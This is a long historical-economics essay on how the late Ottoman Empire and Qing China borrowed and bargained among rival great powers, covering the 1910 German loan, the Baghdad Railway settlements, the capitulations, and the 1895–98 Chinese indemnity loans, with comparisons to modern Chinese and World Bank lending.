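The difference in cash is about 282,000 liras. *The Times* put the extra cost at 240,000 liras or more, which equals four points on 6 million liras, the size of Crédit Mobilier's first instalment. The digitized page of *The Spectator* has "£2.240,000", almost certainly a misreading of "£T.240,000", since £T was the symbol for the Ottoman lira and a loss of 2.24 million would have been nearly a third of the whole loan.

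The cost looks smaller when spread over the life of the bonds. At a price of 86, the government could have raised the same cash by selling 6.71 million liras of bonds. It would have paid about 13,000 liras less in interest each year and repaid about 327,000 liras less in principal.

However, Crédit Mobilier's price depended on a listing that the French government had refused. Cavid could have borrowed at that price only by accepting French conditions, and then the Ottoman Bank would reportedly have offered an even better one. The 282,000 liras are therefore a minimum estimate of what the Ottoman government paid to avoid those conditions. The ministers paid a little under a quarter of a percentage point more in interest to avoid granting privileges, whereas the borrower in the earlier example saved a full point by granting them.

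The Spectator called this "buying freedom from restrictions" and thought the price rather high. The price was about 3 percent of that year's deficit, which seems cheap for keeping foreign officials out of the state's accounts. Even *İkdam*, an opposition newspaper that had been sympathetic to France, argued that the French terms breached the constitution, because the Court of Accounts answered to parliament. The German deal also had a cost beyond the price of the bonds, because French holders then sold Turkish securities and prices fell in Paris and London, which could only make the next loan harder to raise.

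The Ottomans may have exchanged one dependence for another. The German contract set no political conditions, but Helfferich boasted that Germany's position was now stronger than it had been under the old Sultan. In March 1911 the Ottoman government agreed with the Germans to extend the railway to Baghdad and to build a branch line and a port at Alexandretta, on the Mediterranean. Germany did not always lend without conditions; it had held back a loan to Bulgaria until German industry got its share of the orders. Karabulut and Bayrakdar see the Ottoman loan as a preview of the empire's alliance with Germany in the First World War, which they also attribute to a lack of alternatives.

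That reading probably relies too much on hindsight. The Ottoman government later gave up the second part of the German loan, and shortly before the war it was asking for French money again, to buy ships that it promised not to use for war. In 1914 French investors still held well over half of the debt. Germany gave the Ottomans an alternative to French money in 1910, but German investors could not replace French ones, so the prediction in *Le Temps* proved wrong that autumn but right over the next few years. The loan did increase German influence, mainly because Germany had been the only great power willing to lend without demanding control.

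### Chinese loans and World Bank conditions

The loan of 1910 is a single case, and no one can observe what would have happened without the Germans. Modern lending to poor countries provides hundreds of cases. The World Bank, an international lender in which Western governments have the most influence, attaches conditions to many of its loans, such as cutting a deficit, selling state companies or publishing a budget. China usually asks for no such reforms, though it may ask for natural resources as security or contracts for Chinese companies. If a Chinese loan is a real alternative, we would expect the World Bank to ask for less from countries that can get one.

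Angola's choice after its civil war ended in 2002 resembles Cavid's. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund planned to finance reconstruction if Angola freed its markets, opened its accounts and stopped using oil as security for short-term loans. China offered a 17-year loan of $2 billion, secured on oil, at 1.5 percentage points above a standard market rate. Angola took it, and by 2010 China had committed about $14.5 billion.

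Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested whether such alternatives also change the World Bank's own offers. The study covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and compares the average number of conditions on each country's World Bank projects with the aid that China and other lenders had committed to that country the year before. It controls for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all of them in the same year, and factors such as debt and growth. Controlling for the shared changes matters because the average number of conditions fell everywhere, from around 20 or more per project in most years before 2007 to 7.6 in 2013.

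In the 2015 version of the study, Hernandez found 16 percent fewer conditions for each increase of one log point in Chinese aid. Such an increase multiplies aid by about 2.7, so a country whose Chinese aid nearly tripled could expect about three fewer conditions on a loan that would otherwise have had twenty. In the published abstract, the figure is 15 percent fewer conditions "for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid". Taken literally, that would be a far larger effect, but it is probably loose wording for the same result.

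Aid from the major Western donors rarely affected the number of conditions the World Bank imposed, and when it did, the number rose. This fits the theory, because those donors help run the World Bank and have little reason to undercut it. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates seemed to help better-off borrowers, but only before 2000. Poorer countries may also gain less from having alternative lenders. Among middle-income African countries, those that received more than the average from the new lenders had 14.6 conditions per project, compared with 24.1 for the others. Among low-income countries, the gap was less than one condition. These are simple averages, though, and other differences between the countries could explain the gaps.

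This evidence has several weaknesses. The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports and begin only in 2000. Hernandez counted conditions without weighing their importance, so a demand to sell the national railway counts the same as a demand to publish a report. The effect of Chinese aid lost statistical significance in one version of the calculation. The World Bank's database listed no conditions for Angola, so the analysis leaves out the best-known borrower to have walked away. And a government that dislikes reform may both seek Chinese money and bargain harder with the World Bank, so the Chinese money itself may have changed nothing.

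Later studies disagree. Maroof's *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (2020) separated the legal conditions for World Bank payments from benchmarks that only track progress, and also concluded that China was changing how the Bank lends in Africa. Clarke and Dolan (2020) found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the conditions were. *Negotiating over Transparency*, a newer conference paper by McLean, tries to explain why the results vary, arguing that Chinese money helps a borrower only if the World Bank believes the borrower could switch lenders. Pakistan, which votes with China at the United Nations and had 280 Chinese projects by 2017, could credibly threaten to switch, while Argentina, which had no Chinese projects until 2007, could not.

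McLean studied 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017, and measured credibility by how closely a country voted with China and how many Chinese aid projects it had. Both were associated with fewer conditions. Each additional Chinese project was associated with about 1 percent fewer conditions overall, though this result was only weakly significant, and about 3 percent fewer on public administration. Voting had a larger association. Projects in countries that voted one standard deviation further from China had about 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with an average of 2.1 among projects with any such conditions.

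Governments that vote with China may simply be more hostile to the reforms in question, so the voting result may have nothing to do with loans. McLean also found that countries that voted more like the United States got fewer conditions, probably because the United States is the World Bank's most powerful member and favors countries that support it. A borrower can apparently get easier terms from a powerful patron inside the World Bank as well as from a rival outside it. Together, the studies make it plausible that Chinese lending has reduced World Bank conditions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

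McLean found the greatest effect on conditions concerning budgets, courts and the civil service. Some of these conditions would have exposed a government's spending to its own citizens, so a finance minister who escapes them gains room for maneuver but may leave taxpayers less able to see how their money is spent. The same doubt applies to Cavid, whom the French accused of concealment, though an elected parliament had its own right to inspect the accounts.

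### When the debtor needs relief

A government that wants a new loan needs only one lender to agree, but if it cannot repay, it needs most of its lenders to accept losses, and having many of them becomes a problem.

Suppose a government owes lenders A and B £10 million each and can pay only £12 million. If both reduce their claims to £6 million, the government can pay in full and recover. But if only A reduces its claim, the government still owes £16 million and remains in default. If it divides the £12 million in proportion to the claims, A gets £4.5 million and B gets £7.5 million. A's concession has benefited B instead of the government, so each lender will wait for the other to move first. Agreement is harder with ten lenders, because each has to be sure that the other nine will also reduce their claims.

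A debtor can sometimes benefit from these divisions by settling with one group at a time, as the Ottoman government did in 1877. But some relief is possible only when bondholders are organized, and most of the Ottoman debt stayed in default until the bondholders negotiated together in 1881.

Bondholders' organizations can also close the market to a debtor. Sefer describes how they blocked a new issue of bonds by Guatemala in 1873, and declared two years later that Colombia could not raise foreign capital until it had settled its old debts. A debtor wants its creditors to compete when it borrows and to cooperate when it cannot pay, but the organization that makes cooperation possible also makes it easier for them to stop competing. Political aims can complicate relief further. In 1903 Delcassé, who was seeking a share of a railway, was ready to hold up a settlement that French bondholders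 wanted.

Easy borrowing can also make a debt crisis more likely. *China emerging donors and the silent revolution in development assistance* (2014) reports that in 2006 the head of the main committee of Western donors worried that loans from new lenders might worsen poor countries' debts and, because they had so few conditions, let governments put off necessary reforms. The committee's members had their own reasons to worry, since they were losing influence to these lenders, but the risk could still be real.

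In 2008, a group of Chinese companies offered to build $9.2 billion worth of infrastructure in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in return for mining rights. This was at least 90 percent of the country's yearly output, and its existing debt was about as large. As Hernandez recounts, the deal would have disqualified the Congo from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and Western governments. The Congolese government cut the deal to $3 billion and withdrew the mining assets it had offered as security. It had found another lender, but it still needed its old ones to forgive what it owed them, and they could make that depend on how much it borrowed from China.

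## Balancing and blocking: Ottoman survival among powers that each held a veto

Besides loans, the Ottoman Empire needed the great powers to leave its provinces alone, because it could rarely beat them in a war, and to consent to any increase in its customs duties. A province usually stayed Ottoman when the powers could not agree on who should have it, but when they disagreed about a higher tariff, the treasury could not collect the extra revenue.

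### Rivals as protectors

Russia was the Ottomans' most dangerous neighbor, and other powers twice stopped it from dictating to the Sultan. Britain and France fought on the Ottoman side in the Crimean War from 1854. In 1878, after defeating the Ottomans, Russia imposed the Treaty of San Stefano, which created a large Bulgaria under Russian influence that reached the Aegean Sea. Britain and Austria-Hungary objected, and at the Congress of Berlin that summer the powers broke up the new state and returned Macedonia to Ottoman rule.

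The powers that helped the Ottoman Empire took territory in return. Britain obtained the administration of Cyprus in exchange for a promise to defend Ottoman Asia against Russia, and Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia and Herzegovina. France took Tunisia in 1881, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. Sultan Abdülhamid II (r. 1876–1909) therefore had good reason to seek support from a strong power that had not taken any of his provinces.

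Germany had no border with the Ottoman Empire and no colonies near it. *The Eve of World War I*, the opening chapter of a history of German–Ottoman relations during the war, describes how Prussian officers came to reform the Sultan's army, German arms makers outbid his older suppliers, and the Kaiser visited him twice. In 1888 a group led by Deutsche Bank won its first railway concession in Anatolia. According to *Corporate geopolitics* (Gerza 2026), a thesis based on British and German archives, British and French investors owned every railway in the empire's Asian provinces at the time.

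Abdülhamid added a competitor rather than changing protectors, and the Young Turks who overthrew him mostly continued this policy. In 1914 they had about 70 Germans advising the army and almost as many Britons advising the navy. Britain still sold the empire far more goods than Germany did, and French investors held most of the Ottoman debt.

Balancing did not stop the losses. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia outright in 1908, Italy took Libya in 1911–12, and the Balkan states took most of the empire's remaining European territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Germany was allied to both Austria-Hungary and Italy and did not defend the empire against either. The powers mainly opposed gains that would strengthen a rival. They often accepted an Ottoman loss if it strengthened no major rival or if they had received something in return.

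### Do states between rivals survive?

Rivalry may even make the state in the middle more likely to disappear. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argued that buffer states, those lying between two rivals, are especially vulnerable. Each rival may prefer to leave the buffer independent, but neither can credibly promise not to seize it, so each fears that the other will do so first and gain an advantage. A buffer can therefore lose its independence even when both rivals would have preferred to preserve it, which is a different danger from the two agreeing to divide it.

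Fazal tested this with event history analysis, which estimates a state's risk of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. The analysis controlled for each state's power and alliances and for the change in world politics after 1945. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die, while a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. After 1945, states almost never died through conquest or occupation.

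The available figures come second-hand from Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on the article. According to the notes, 50 of 202 states had died since 1816, 35 of them violently. A state counted as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. A buffer state's annual risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states. If other states had a 0.2 percent annual risk, each would have about an 11 percent chance of dying violently within 60 years, compared with about 25 percent for a buffer state.

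Territorial disputes might explain both the rivalry and the conquests, and then being a buffer would not cause the conquests. Lemke, in *How States Die*, uses a broader definition of a state that includes any political entity that acts like one. Buffers still die more often under that definition, and territorial disagreements do not explain the difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that states between rivals are generally safe, but they don't show that the Ottoman Empire would have lasted longer if Britain and France had been indifferent to Russia's advance. The statistics compare buffers with all other states, many of which had no powerful neighbor that wanted their land. They also record only the death of a whole state, so an empire that loses Bulgaria, Tunisia, Egypt and Libya over a few decades still counts as a survivor.

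In the later book *State Death*, Fazal makes an exception for rare cases in which something limits the neighbors' resources or incentives to conquer. The Ottoman heartland was probably one of these cases for a long time, because a power that seized Istanbul risked war with several others at once, a deterrent that Tunisia lacked.

### A tariff that needed everyone's consent

In 1903, when it issued its first bonds for the Baghdad Railway, the Ottoman government asked the powers for permission to raise its import duty from 8 to 11 percent, then waited four years. Earle's *Turkey, the Great Powers, and the Bagdad Railway* (1923) links the request to the railway, because without more revenue the treasury could not afford the guarantees that investors wanted for the next stretches of line. Cavid Bey and the directors of Deutsche Bank supplied information for the book.

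British politicians openly discussed the bargaining value of their consent. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1906), Lord Newton said that as long as the duty stayed at 8 percent, Britain had "a good card in our hand". He wanted to use it to gain a share in the railway. Lord Lansdowne, a former foreign secretary, said Britain could use its consent as a lever in negotiations with the Ottomans on any subject. Lord Fitzmaurice, speaking for the government, was more cautious. He thought Britain would look like the dog in the manger if it refused the increase only because it might indirectly help the railway.

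Britain also had a commercial reason to hesitate. Newton cited a Foreign Office estimate that 60 percent of the extra duty would fall on British goods. The increase would bring in about £750,000 a year. Bondholders would take a quarter of this under the debt settlement of 1903, leaving about £560,000 for the Ottoman government.

The powers wanted all of that money spent in Macedonia, where the local budget had a deficit of about £600,000 a year. Much of the deficit came from the large army the Sultan kept there against rebels and neighboring states. The powers had already sent warships to make him accept an international commission to supervise Macedonian finances.

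Six powers and the Ottoman government signed an agreement on April 25, 1907, which Britain published in its Treaty Series as *Protocol between the United Kingdom, Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, and Turkey* (1909). It allowed the 11 percent duty for seven years. The Ottoman share had to go "exclusively" to the three Macedonian provinces, and the Ottoman Public Debt Administration would pay it into their budget. The government also had to:

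- change its mining law and several customs rules, and spend 100,000 liras on customs buildings
- accept whatever changes the financial commission made to the Macedonian budget
- supply all the recruits that the foreign general in charge of the Macedonian police asked for.

If it broke any of these promises, the powers could reconsider their consent. It still needed the approval of other states with treaty rights, and Germany insisted on a separate convention first.

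In Buchanan and Yoon's model of permits, consent costs the most when each veto holder sets its own price. The six powers avoided this by negotiating together, and their need to agree restrained some demands. Fitzmaurice said Britain had settled for weaker reforms in Macedonia because it could not persuade the other powers to ask for more. Even so, the price of their joint consent was the entire Ottoman share of the new revenue.

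The condition was hard to enforce because Macedonia was Ottoman territory, and customs money spent there could free other money for use elsewhere. When a member of Parliament asked whether the increase might help to pay for the railway, Grey, the foreign secretary, replied that the Ottoman share was earmarked for Macedonia (Hansard, 1907). The government had been franker in an earlier answer, admitting that the use of the remaining Ottoman revenue was a matter of "opinion or conjecture" (Hansard, 1907). In June 1908 the Ottoman government arranged the finance for another 840 kilometers of track and pledged its surplus from the Debt Administration as security.

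The powers could also threaten to withdraw consent they had already given. In the same file as Bertie's dispatch about the 1910 loan, a British official suggested hinting to the Sultan that Britain might withdraw its agreement to the extra 3 percent unless he paid off a deficit.

### How the railway got stuck

The Baghdad Railway did not legally need the consent of all the powers, but it needed money, much of which their governments controlled. In December 1905 Grey adopted the principle that Britain would join only if France, Russia and Germany agreed at the same time. Gerza shows how this condition made commercial deals depend on distant political disputes.

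In November 1906 the French bank Crédit Lyonnais was willing to finance the railway, but Clemenceau, the French prime minister, pressed it to withdraw. A few months later the Germans offered to connect the line to French railways in Syria. Auboyneau, a French banker, refused unless Britain could join, and the German negotiator rejected that condition. Meanwhile Grey told the French and Russians that Britain wanted to build and control the section from north of Baghdad to the Persian Gulf. The Russian foreign minister had expected the whole line to be international, and concluded that Britain was looking after only itself.

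These governments did not all want to stop the railway. Constans, the French ambassador in Istanbul, thought that it would be built whatever they did and that France was making a serious mistake by helping Britain obstruct it. But each government's conditions limited what the others could accept.

The first 200 kilometers took 19 months to build and cost less than expected. The line reached Bulgurlu in 1904, and the company laid almost no more track for five years. The Taurus mountains and the revolution of 1908 were partly to blame, but a shortage of money also delayed work across the mountains. In August 1914, according to *The Eve of World War I*, the route from the Bosporus to Baghdad still had gaps of about 825 kilometers.

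In December 1909, Cassel, the British financier, and Gwinner of Deutsche Bank agreed in principle on a separate company for the railway section from Baghdad to the Gulf, with half the shares for British investors. But Grey wanted Germany and the Ottoman Empire to give up all their rights south of Baghdad in return for British consent to a further rise in Ottoman customs duties. The German foreign secretary warned that the German public would expect compensation for this. British officials replied that letting the Ottoman government raise duties on its own imports was compensation enough.

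The Ottomans wanted to raise customs duties from 11 to 15 percent. In June 1912 Grey told Parliament that the powers had not agreed (Hansard 1912). Britain was the main obstacle. Germany wanted the Ottomans to have more customs revenue because it would help pay the railway guarantees. Delay was also becoming more dangerous, since the powers had approved the 11 percent rate only until July 1914.

### Persia and the first break in the deadlock

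Persia, now Iran, shows what could happen to a state when the rivals on either side of it settled their differences. It lay between Russia and British India, and its rulers had long tried to use each power against the other. In August 1907, without consulting the Persian government, Britain and Russia promised to respect Persia's independence and divided it into zones. Britain would seek no concessions in the north and Russia none in the southeast, but both could compete for them in the area between.

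Persia survived the agreement, but Britain became much less useful to it as a counterweight to Russia. In 1911 the Persian parliament hired an American, Morgan Shuster, to reform the country's finances. Russia demanded his dismissal and sent troops, and Britain did not resist. Shuster left, and the parliament was closed by the end of the year.

In August 1911 Germany recognized Russia's sphere in northern Persia, and in return Russia dropped its opposition to the Baghdad Railway in the Ottoman Empire. The deal reduced Persia's room for maneuver, because Germany might otherwise have offered it an alternative to Russia.

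This agreement also weakened Grey's rule that all four powers must act together. Gerza thinks Russia acted without properly consulting France and Britain, while Earle thought it had consulted both and perhaps obtained their consent. Either way, France and Britain no longer had to defend Russia's objections and could bargain for themselves.

### Who got what in 1913 and 1914

The Ottoman government took an active part in these bargains. In March 1911 it persuaded the German company to surrender its rights south of Baghdad, which removed the main British objection. That summer Britain proposed to divide ownership of the line from Baghdad to Basra equally among British, French, German, Russian and Ottoman investors. The Ottomans refused to admit the Russians or to exempt British ships from tolls on the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway between Basra and the Gulf.

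The Balkan Wars weakened the Ottoman government, which lost territory and revenue and quickly needed a loan and a higher tariff. It needed permission from several powers at once, and their quarrels were preventing them from giving it. The government therefore urged its rival creditors to make peace, and pressed the Ottoman Bank and Deutsche Bank to negotiate with each other. A borrower looking only for the cheapest loan would have had little reason to do this.

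Three agreements followed. Britain and the Ottoman Empire settled most of their disputes in July 1913. French and German banks divided up railway concessions in February 1914, in an agreement that their governments' representatives also signed. Britain and Germany initialed a convention on June 15, 1914. The table lists the main results, drawn mostly from Earle's account of the terms.

| Party | Railways | Rivers, ports and oil | Finance |
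|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Two directors on the Baghdad Railway's board, a veto on any extension beyond Basra, over 200 miles of extensions to a British line in western Anatolia | Half of a company with a 60-year monopoly on river steamers, 40% of the ports of Baghdad and Basra, half of the Turkish Petroleum Company | Equal freight rates for British goods |
| France | Concessions for over 2,000 miles in northern Anatolia and Syria | Ports on the Black Sea and the Syrian coast | Repayment for its Baghdad Railway shares, and the business of a $100 million Ottoman loan |
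| Germany | Control of the Baghdad Railway and a sphere along its route | 20% of the river company, a quarter of the Turkish Petroleum Company | British and French support for revenue to pay the guarantees |
| Ottoman Empire | The prospect of new lines in both French and German spheres | What remained of its half of the river company | The French loan, and support for a 15% import duty |

The Ottomans also accepted Britain's special position in the Gulf and promised not to interfere in Kuwait, though the Sultan remained its nominal overlord. Grey said the railway clause only assured Britain that nobody else could build a line to the Gulf without its consent, and did not give Britain the right to build one itself.

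Some of the compromises between Britain and Germany came at Ottoman expense. The Anglo-Ottoman agreement had reserved half of the river company for Ottoman investors. A draft of the Anglo-German convention, in Qatar Digital Library's *Baghad Railway*, gave the Baghdad Railway 20 percent of the company. All of it came from the Ottoman half, which fell to 30 percent while the British kept their half.

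The extra revenue was valuable, but the agreements that lifted the vetoes on it directed much of it to foreign companies. The 1906 estimate was that a four-point rise in customs duties would bring in about £1 million a year, or £750,000 after the bondholders took their quarter. Trade had grown since, so the true figure may have been higher. But the French loan of about £20 million at 5 percent added £1 million a year in interest. Britain also agreed that the new customs revenue could go toward the Baghdad Railway, and the French and German groups expected subsidies for their lines in roughly equal proportion.

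The settlements nevertheless ended a decade of obstruction to railways, which could unite a large empire and move its crops and troops. Earle reports that the Young Turks were delighted that construction could go ahead. They knew the dangers, he writes, but believed they could not escape foreign control until they had modernized the country, and could not modernize it without foreign capital.

The Ottomans lost the benefit of competition for future railways because Deutsche Bank and the Ottoman Bank promised not to seek concessions in each other's spheres. An Ottoman minister who wanted a line in Syria could no longer ask the Germans for a better offer. Lichnowsky, the German ambassador who negotiated with Grey, later wrote that the real purpose of the treaties was to divide Asia Minor into spheres of interest. Sir Mark Sykes, a British member of Parliament, told the Commons in March 1914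 that the French concessions would lead to the collapse of the empire.

The powers had not yet divided the empire politically, and the Ottoman government could still refuse their demands. Italy wanted concessions near Adalia, on the southern coast, in return for giving back islands it had occupied in the war over Libya, but the Ottomans refused to grant concessions to recover their own territory. *Bagdad and Mesopotamia* (Otago Witness, 1914) reported that the Anglo-German deal still needed "Turkey's approval on some material points". War broke out before Britain and Germany could sign the final treaty, so nobody can know whether the spheres would have become protectorates or whether the railways would have made the empire strong enough to resist.

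### The end of the capitulations

The railway agreements did not give the empire an ally. In May 1914 Talat, the interior minister, proposed an alliance to Russia, and in July Cemal, the navy minister, sought closer relations with France. Both powers politely declined. On July 22 Enver, the war minister, approached Germany and warned that the Ottomans would otherwise have to join the Entente, the alignment of Britain, France and Russia.

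The German ambassador, Wangenheim, turned Enver down. Two days later, with a European war in sight, the Kaiser overruled Wangenheim. Germany and the Ottoman government signed a secret alliance on August 2. *The Eve of World War I* leaves open whether Enver's threat was a bluff, because the Kaiser accepted so quickly that nobody tested it. The Entente's earlier refusals make the threat look weak, but the approach of war had made Ottoman help, or even neutrality, much more valuable to both sides.

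The Ottoman government stayed out of the fighting for three months and used the time to bargain. The Entente offered to guarantee its territory if it remained neutral. Ottoman ministers also wanted to abolish the capitulations, which gave foreigners legal and tax privileges. The Entente was prepared to discuss concessions, but wanted judicial reforms before its subjects gave up their legal privileges. On August 6, when Germany needed shelter in the Straits for two warships, its ambassador, Wangenheim, had already promised to help abolish the capitulations.

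On September 9 the government announced that it would abolish the capitulations itself on October 1. Although German armies were then fighting the French and British on the Marne, the ambassadors of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Russia and Italy sent almost identical protests, arguing that the Ottomans could not cancel the privileges alone. Wangenheim was among the harshest critics, despite the secret alliance and his promise.

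The powers were fighting over who would dominate Europe, but their merchants in Istanbul all benefited from the same tax exemptions. Rivalry had never given any power much reason to compete by offering to give these up. A bank could win a whole loan from its competitors by offering a cheaper one, but a power that gave up its exemptions would have put its own merchants at a disadvantage, and the Ottoman government would still have had to persuade all the other powers to do the same.

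The protests failed because no one was willing to enforce them. In peacetime the powers could send warships together or close their markets to Ottoman bonds. But in September 1914 the Entente feared driving the Ottomans into the war, and Germany wanted them to enter it. The German and Austro-Hungarian ambassadors privately told the grand vizier that they would not press the matter for now. The Ottoman government could order its customs officers to charge more without a foreign signature. On October 1 it raised the import duty to 15 percent, the rate that Britain had promised to support in treaties that never came into force.

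Germany formally accepted the abolition of the capitulations in 1917, while it still needed its Ottoman ally. The victorious Allies tried to restore them in 1920 but gave them up in the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923, after Turkish nationalists had defeated the Greek army in Anatolia. Turkey still had to accept limits on its tariff until 1929.

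## Bidding for privileges: the Qing indemnity loans and the scramble of 1895 to 1898

Chinese officials had an old maxim for dealing with dangerous neighbors, *yi yi zhi yi*, or using foreigners to check foreigners. Earlier dynasties had set the peoples of the northern frontier against one another, and in the nineteenth century Qing officials tried the same with the European powers, much as Ottoman sultans did. The Ottomans could sometimes wait for the powers to block one another. But China had just lost a war with Japan in 1895 and needed help and money quickly, so its officials had to offer something in return. Over the next four years the powers competed for railways, ports and provinces.

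### Li Hongzhang looks for a protector

Li Hongzhang governed the province around Beijing and commanded the best of China's army and navy. In early 1895, with the war against Japan going badly, he offered the British envoy an alliance under which Britain would lead the peace talks and, for a limited period, run China's administration, armed forces, railways and mines. According to Skřivan and Skřivan's *Great Powers and the Sino-Japanese War 1894–1895*, the envoy ignored the offer because he knew that China had made similar ones to the Russian and French envoys. When Li reached Japan in March for the peace talks, he began by proposing an alliance against the West.

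Li was selling an exclusive position, so he lacked the advantage a seller usually gains from approaching several buyers. A power that accepted the position could not be sure that China would keep the others out, and it would also have had to deal with a victorious Japan.

Japan presented its terms on April 1, and Li made sure the powers heard about them. The peace treaty of April 17 gave Japan an indemnity of 200 million taels, Taiwan, and the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria, including the naval base at Port Arthur. Six days later Russia, France and Germany gave Japan "friendly advice" to return Liaodong. Li's leak may have changed little, since Japan's own envoy had told the German government about the demand for Liaodong on April 2.

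Each of the three had its own reasons. Russia was building the Trans-Siberian Railway, and some of its officials already wanted to run the last section through Manchuria, where a Japanese base would have been in the way. France was Russia's ally. Germany wanted better relations with Russia, and its chancellor, Hohenlohe, had advised the Kaiser in March to acquire footholds on the Chinese coast.

Britain stayed out because its cabinet decided on April 8 that the peace terms did not threaten British interests enough to justify using force. British trade was mostly in central and southern China, Japan's demand for more open ports would help British merchants, and some British politicians already saw Japan as a counterweight to Russia.

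Japan found no power willing to support it and gave way. China paid Japan another 30 million taels for the peninsula. The three powers did not challenge the loss of Taiwan or the original indemnity. As in the Ottoman Empire, they opposed only the gain that would have strengthened a rival in a place that mattered to them.

China had not agreed with the powers that rescued it on what they would receive in return. Russia asked for a railway across Manchuria in 1896 and for Port Arthur in 1898. Germany seized a bay in Shandong province in 1897. France wanted railways and a port in the south.

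### Who made the better offer?

*从资本市场看历史* (杨, 赵 and 张, 2020), a study of Chinese bond prices, puts the indemnity of 200 million taels at about £31 million. The Qing treasury could not pay this from its own revenue, and foreign banks competed to lend it the money.

On June 7, 1895, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that Russia would borrow £17 million in Paris at 4 percent and lend it to China at 5 percent, in return for permission to take the Siberian railway through Manchuria. *New Loans* in the Star (Christchurch) carried this report and followed it two days later with a different plan, under which China would borrow 400 million francs in Paris at 4 percent and Russia would guarantee the loan. The second plan went ahead, and the railway was delayed.

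The news annoyed the German government, which had thought it was acting with Russia. According to a cable from Berlin in the Ashburton Guardian's *The Chinese Loan*, people there thought China had been disloyal. Germany had helped to recover Liaodong, but its bankers had received nothing.

China tried to repair the damage. On June 29 it was willing to give Russia and France half the loan if Britain and Germany got the other half, according to a cable from Shanghai in the New Zealand Herald's *The Chinese Loan*. This would have rewarded Germany and kept both camps as creditors. But the French and Russian banks kept the whole loan. China also promised not to borrow again that year, as the Star (Christchurch) reported, and so gave up the option of borrowing elsewhere for about six months. The Otago Daily Times' *The Chinese Loan* argued that Russia had gained a financial hold over China that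 would be hard to shake off.

The main British and German banks in China, HSBC and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank, responded with the London Agreement of 1895. As Fitzpatrick recounts, they promised to share equally all loans to the Chinese government and the provinces. Either could lend alone only if the other declined to take part. The agreement gave them a better chance against the French and Russian banks, but it also meant that China could no longer get the two to bid against each other. They handled the second indemnity loan in 1896 and the third in 1898.

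The interest rates of the three loans are a poor guide to their cost, because investors paid different prices for the bonds and waited different lengths of time for repayment. A better measure is the yield, *y*, the rate at which the price equals the present value of everything the borrower will pay. If China pays an amount A every year for n years on each £100 of bonds, then

price = A × (1 − (1 + y)^−n) / y.

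For the loan of 1898, 杨 and colleagues give yearly payments of about £830,000, or £5.19 on each £100 of bonds. Investors paid £90 for each £100, and the loan ran for 45 years, so the yield was about 5.2 percent. *Kaiserreich China*, a German handbook for investors, gives the terms of the first loan, and a later edition gives those of the second. The table assumes that China repaid these two loans in equal yearly amounts too.

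| | 1895 | 1896 | 1898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | French and Russian | British and German | British and German |
| Face value | £15.8 million | £16 million | £16 million |
| Interest rate | 4% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Years to repay | 36 | 36 | 45 |
| Price paid by investors (% of face value) | 99.2 | 98.75 and 99, in two parts | 90 |
| Yield to investors | 4.1% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Total repaid for each £100 that investors paid | £192 | £220 | about £260 |

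The 1898 loan was slightly more expensive than the 1896 loan, although its interest rate was half a point lower. The French and Russian offer of 1895 was the best by a full percentage point. China's costs were higher than these yields because the banks kept part of what investors paid, but that is unlikely to change the ranking of the first two loans. Even if the British and German banks had kept nothing, the French and Russian banks would have had to keep almost 13 percent of the face value for the two loans to cost China the same.

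The first loan was cheap because of the Russian guarantee. In the same month, investors in London and Berlin bought a small, unguaranteed Chinese loan at prices that yielded about 5.3 to 5.5 percent. If China had raised the first indemnity loan on the terms of 1896, it would have paid about £120,000 more each year for 36 years. Avoiding those payments was worth about £2 million in 1895.

Russia guaranteed the loan to gain influence, just as the lender's government in the earlier example gave up a percentage point of interest. But the guarantee would cost Russia money only if China defaulted, and 杨 and colleagues note that China paid its customs-backed bonds on time until 1939.

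China could speed up repayment of the first loan from 1910, but it could not repay the two later loans early, even if it found a lower interest rate. By the end of 1910 the bonds of 1896 were selling in Berlin for more than their face value, a sign that China could have borrowed at less than 5 percent.

### The price of a Russian alliance

Russia's finance minister, Witte, wanted to shorten the Trans-Siberian Railway by taking it across Manchuria to Vladivostok. The Russian envoy in Beijing asked for permission in April 1896 but did not get it. Li Hongzhang then traveled to Russia for the coronation of Nicholas II, where Witte and the Tsar pressed him to agree. *British Interests and the Struggle of Russia and France for Leases* (Skřivan and Skřivan, 2021) reports that Li wanted China to build the line with its own money and to use the European track width, which Russian trains could not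 run on, and that Witte replied that China did not have the money. Li could hardly deny this, because China had an indemnity to pay.

In June China and Russia signed a secret fifteen-year alliance against Japan, which also granted the railway. A Russian-controlled company would own the line for 80 years, though China could buy it back after 36. The company would set the freight rates, pay no taxes and carry Russian troops for free.

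Historians disagree about why Li signed. A former official of the Russian foreign ministry claimed that Li went home with two million roubles. Witte admitted that Li was corrupt in other matters but denied that there was a bribe in this one. Li also had political reasons to sign, since Britain had disappointed him during the war and he feared another Japanese attack.

An alliance with Russia fit the policy of using foreigners to check foreigners, because Russia had an army nearby and wanted to keep Japan out of Manchuria. But Russia could use a railway through Manchuria to send troops to occupy the region as well as to defend it. Count Kapnist, who ran the Asian department of the Russian foreign ministry, had opposed Witte's plan because he expected it to end in military occupation and perhaps the division of China.

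China could still refuse some Russian requests. In 1897 a Russian prince came to Beijing with gifts for the court and asked for a branch line toward a Korean port. Skřivan and Skřivan report that Li's enthusiasm faded once he had received his bribe, and the mission failed. That June the British envoy, MacDonald, asked Li whether he had promised Russia any ports. Li said he had not, and explained that giving a port to one power would bring similar demands from the rest and might end in China's partition.

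### Germany takes a bay and Russia takes a port

In November 1897 German forces occupied Jiaozhou Bay in Shandong. The Chinese government again looked for a counterweight and agreed to let a Russian squadron spend the winter at Port Arthur, hoping this would restrain Germany. It also let British warships in.
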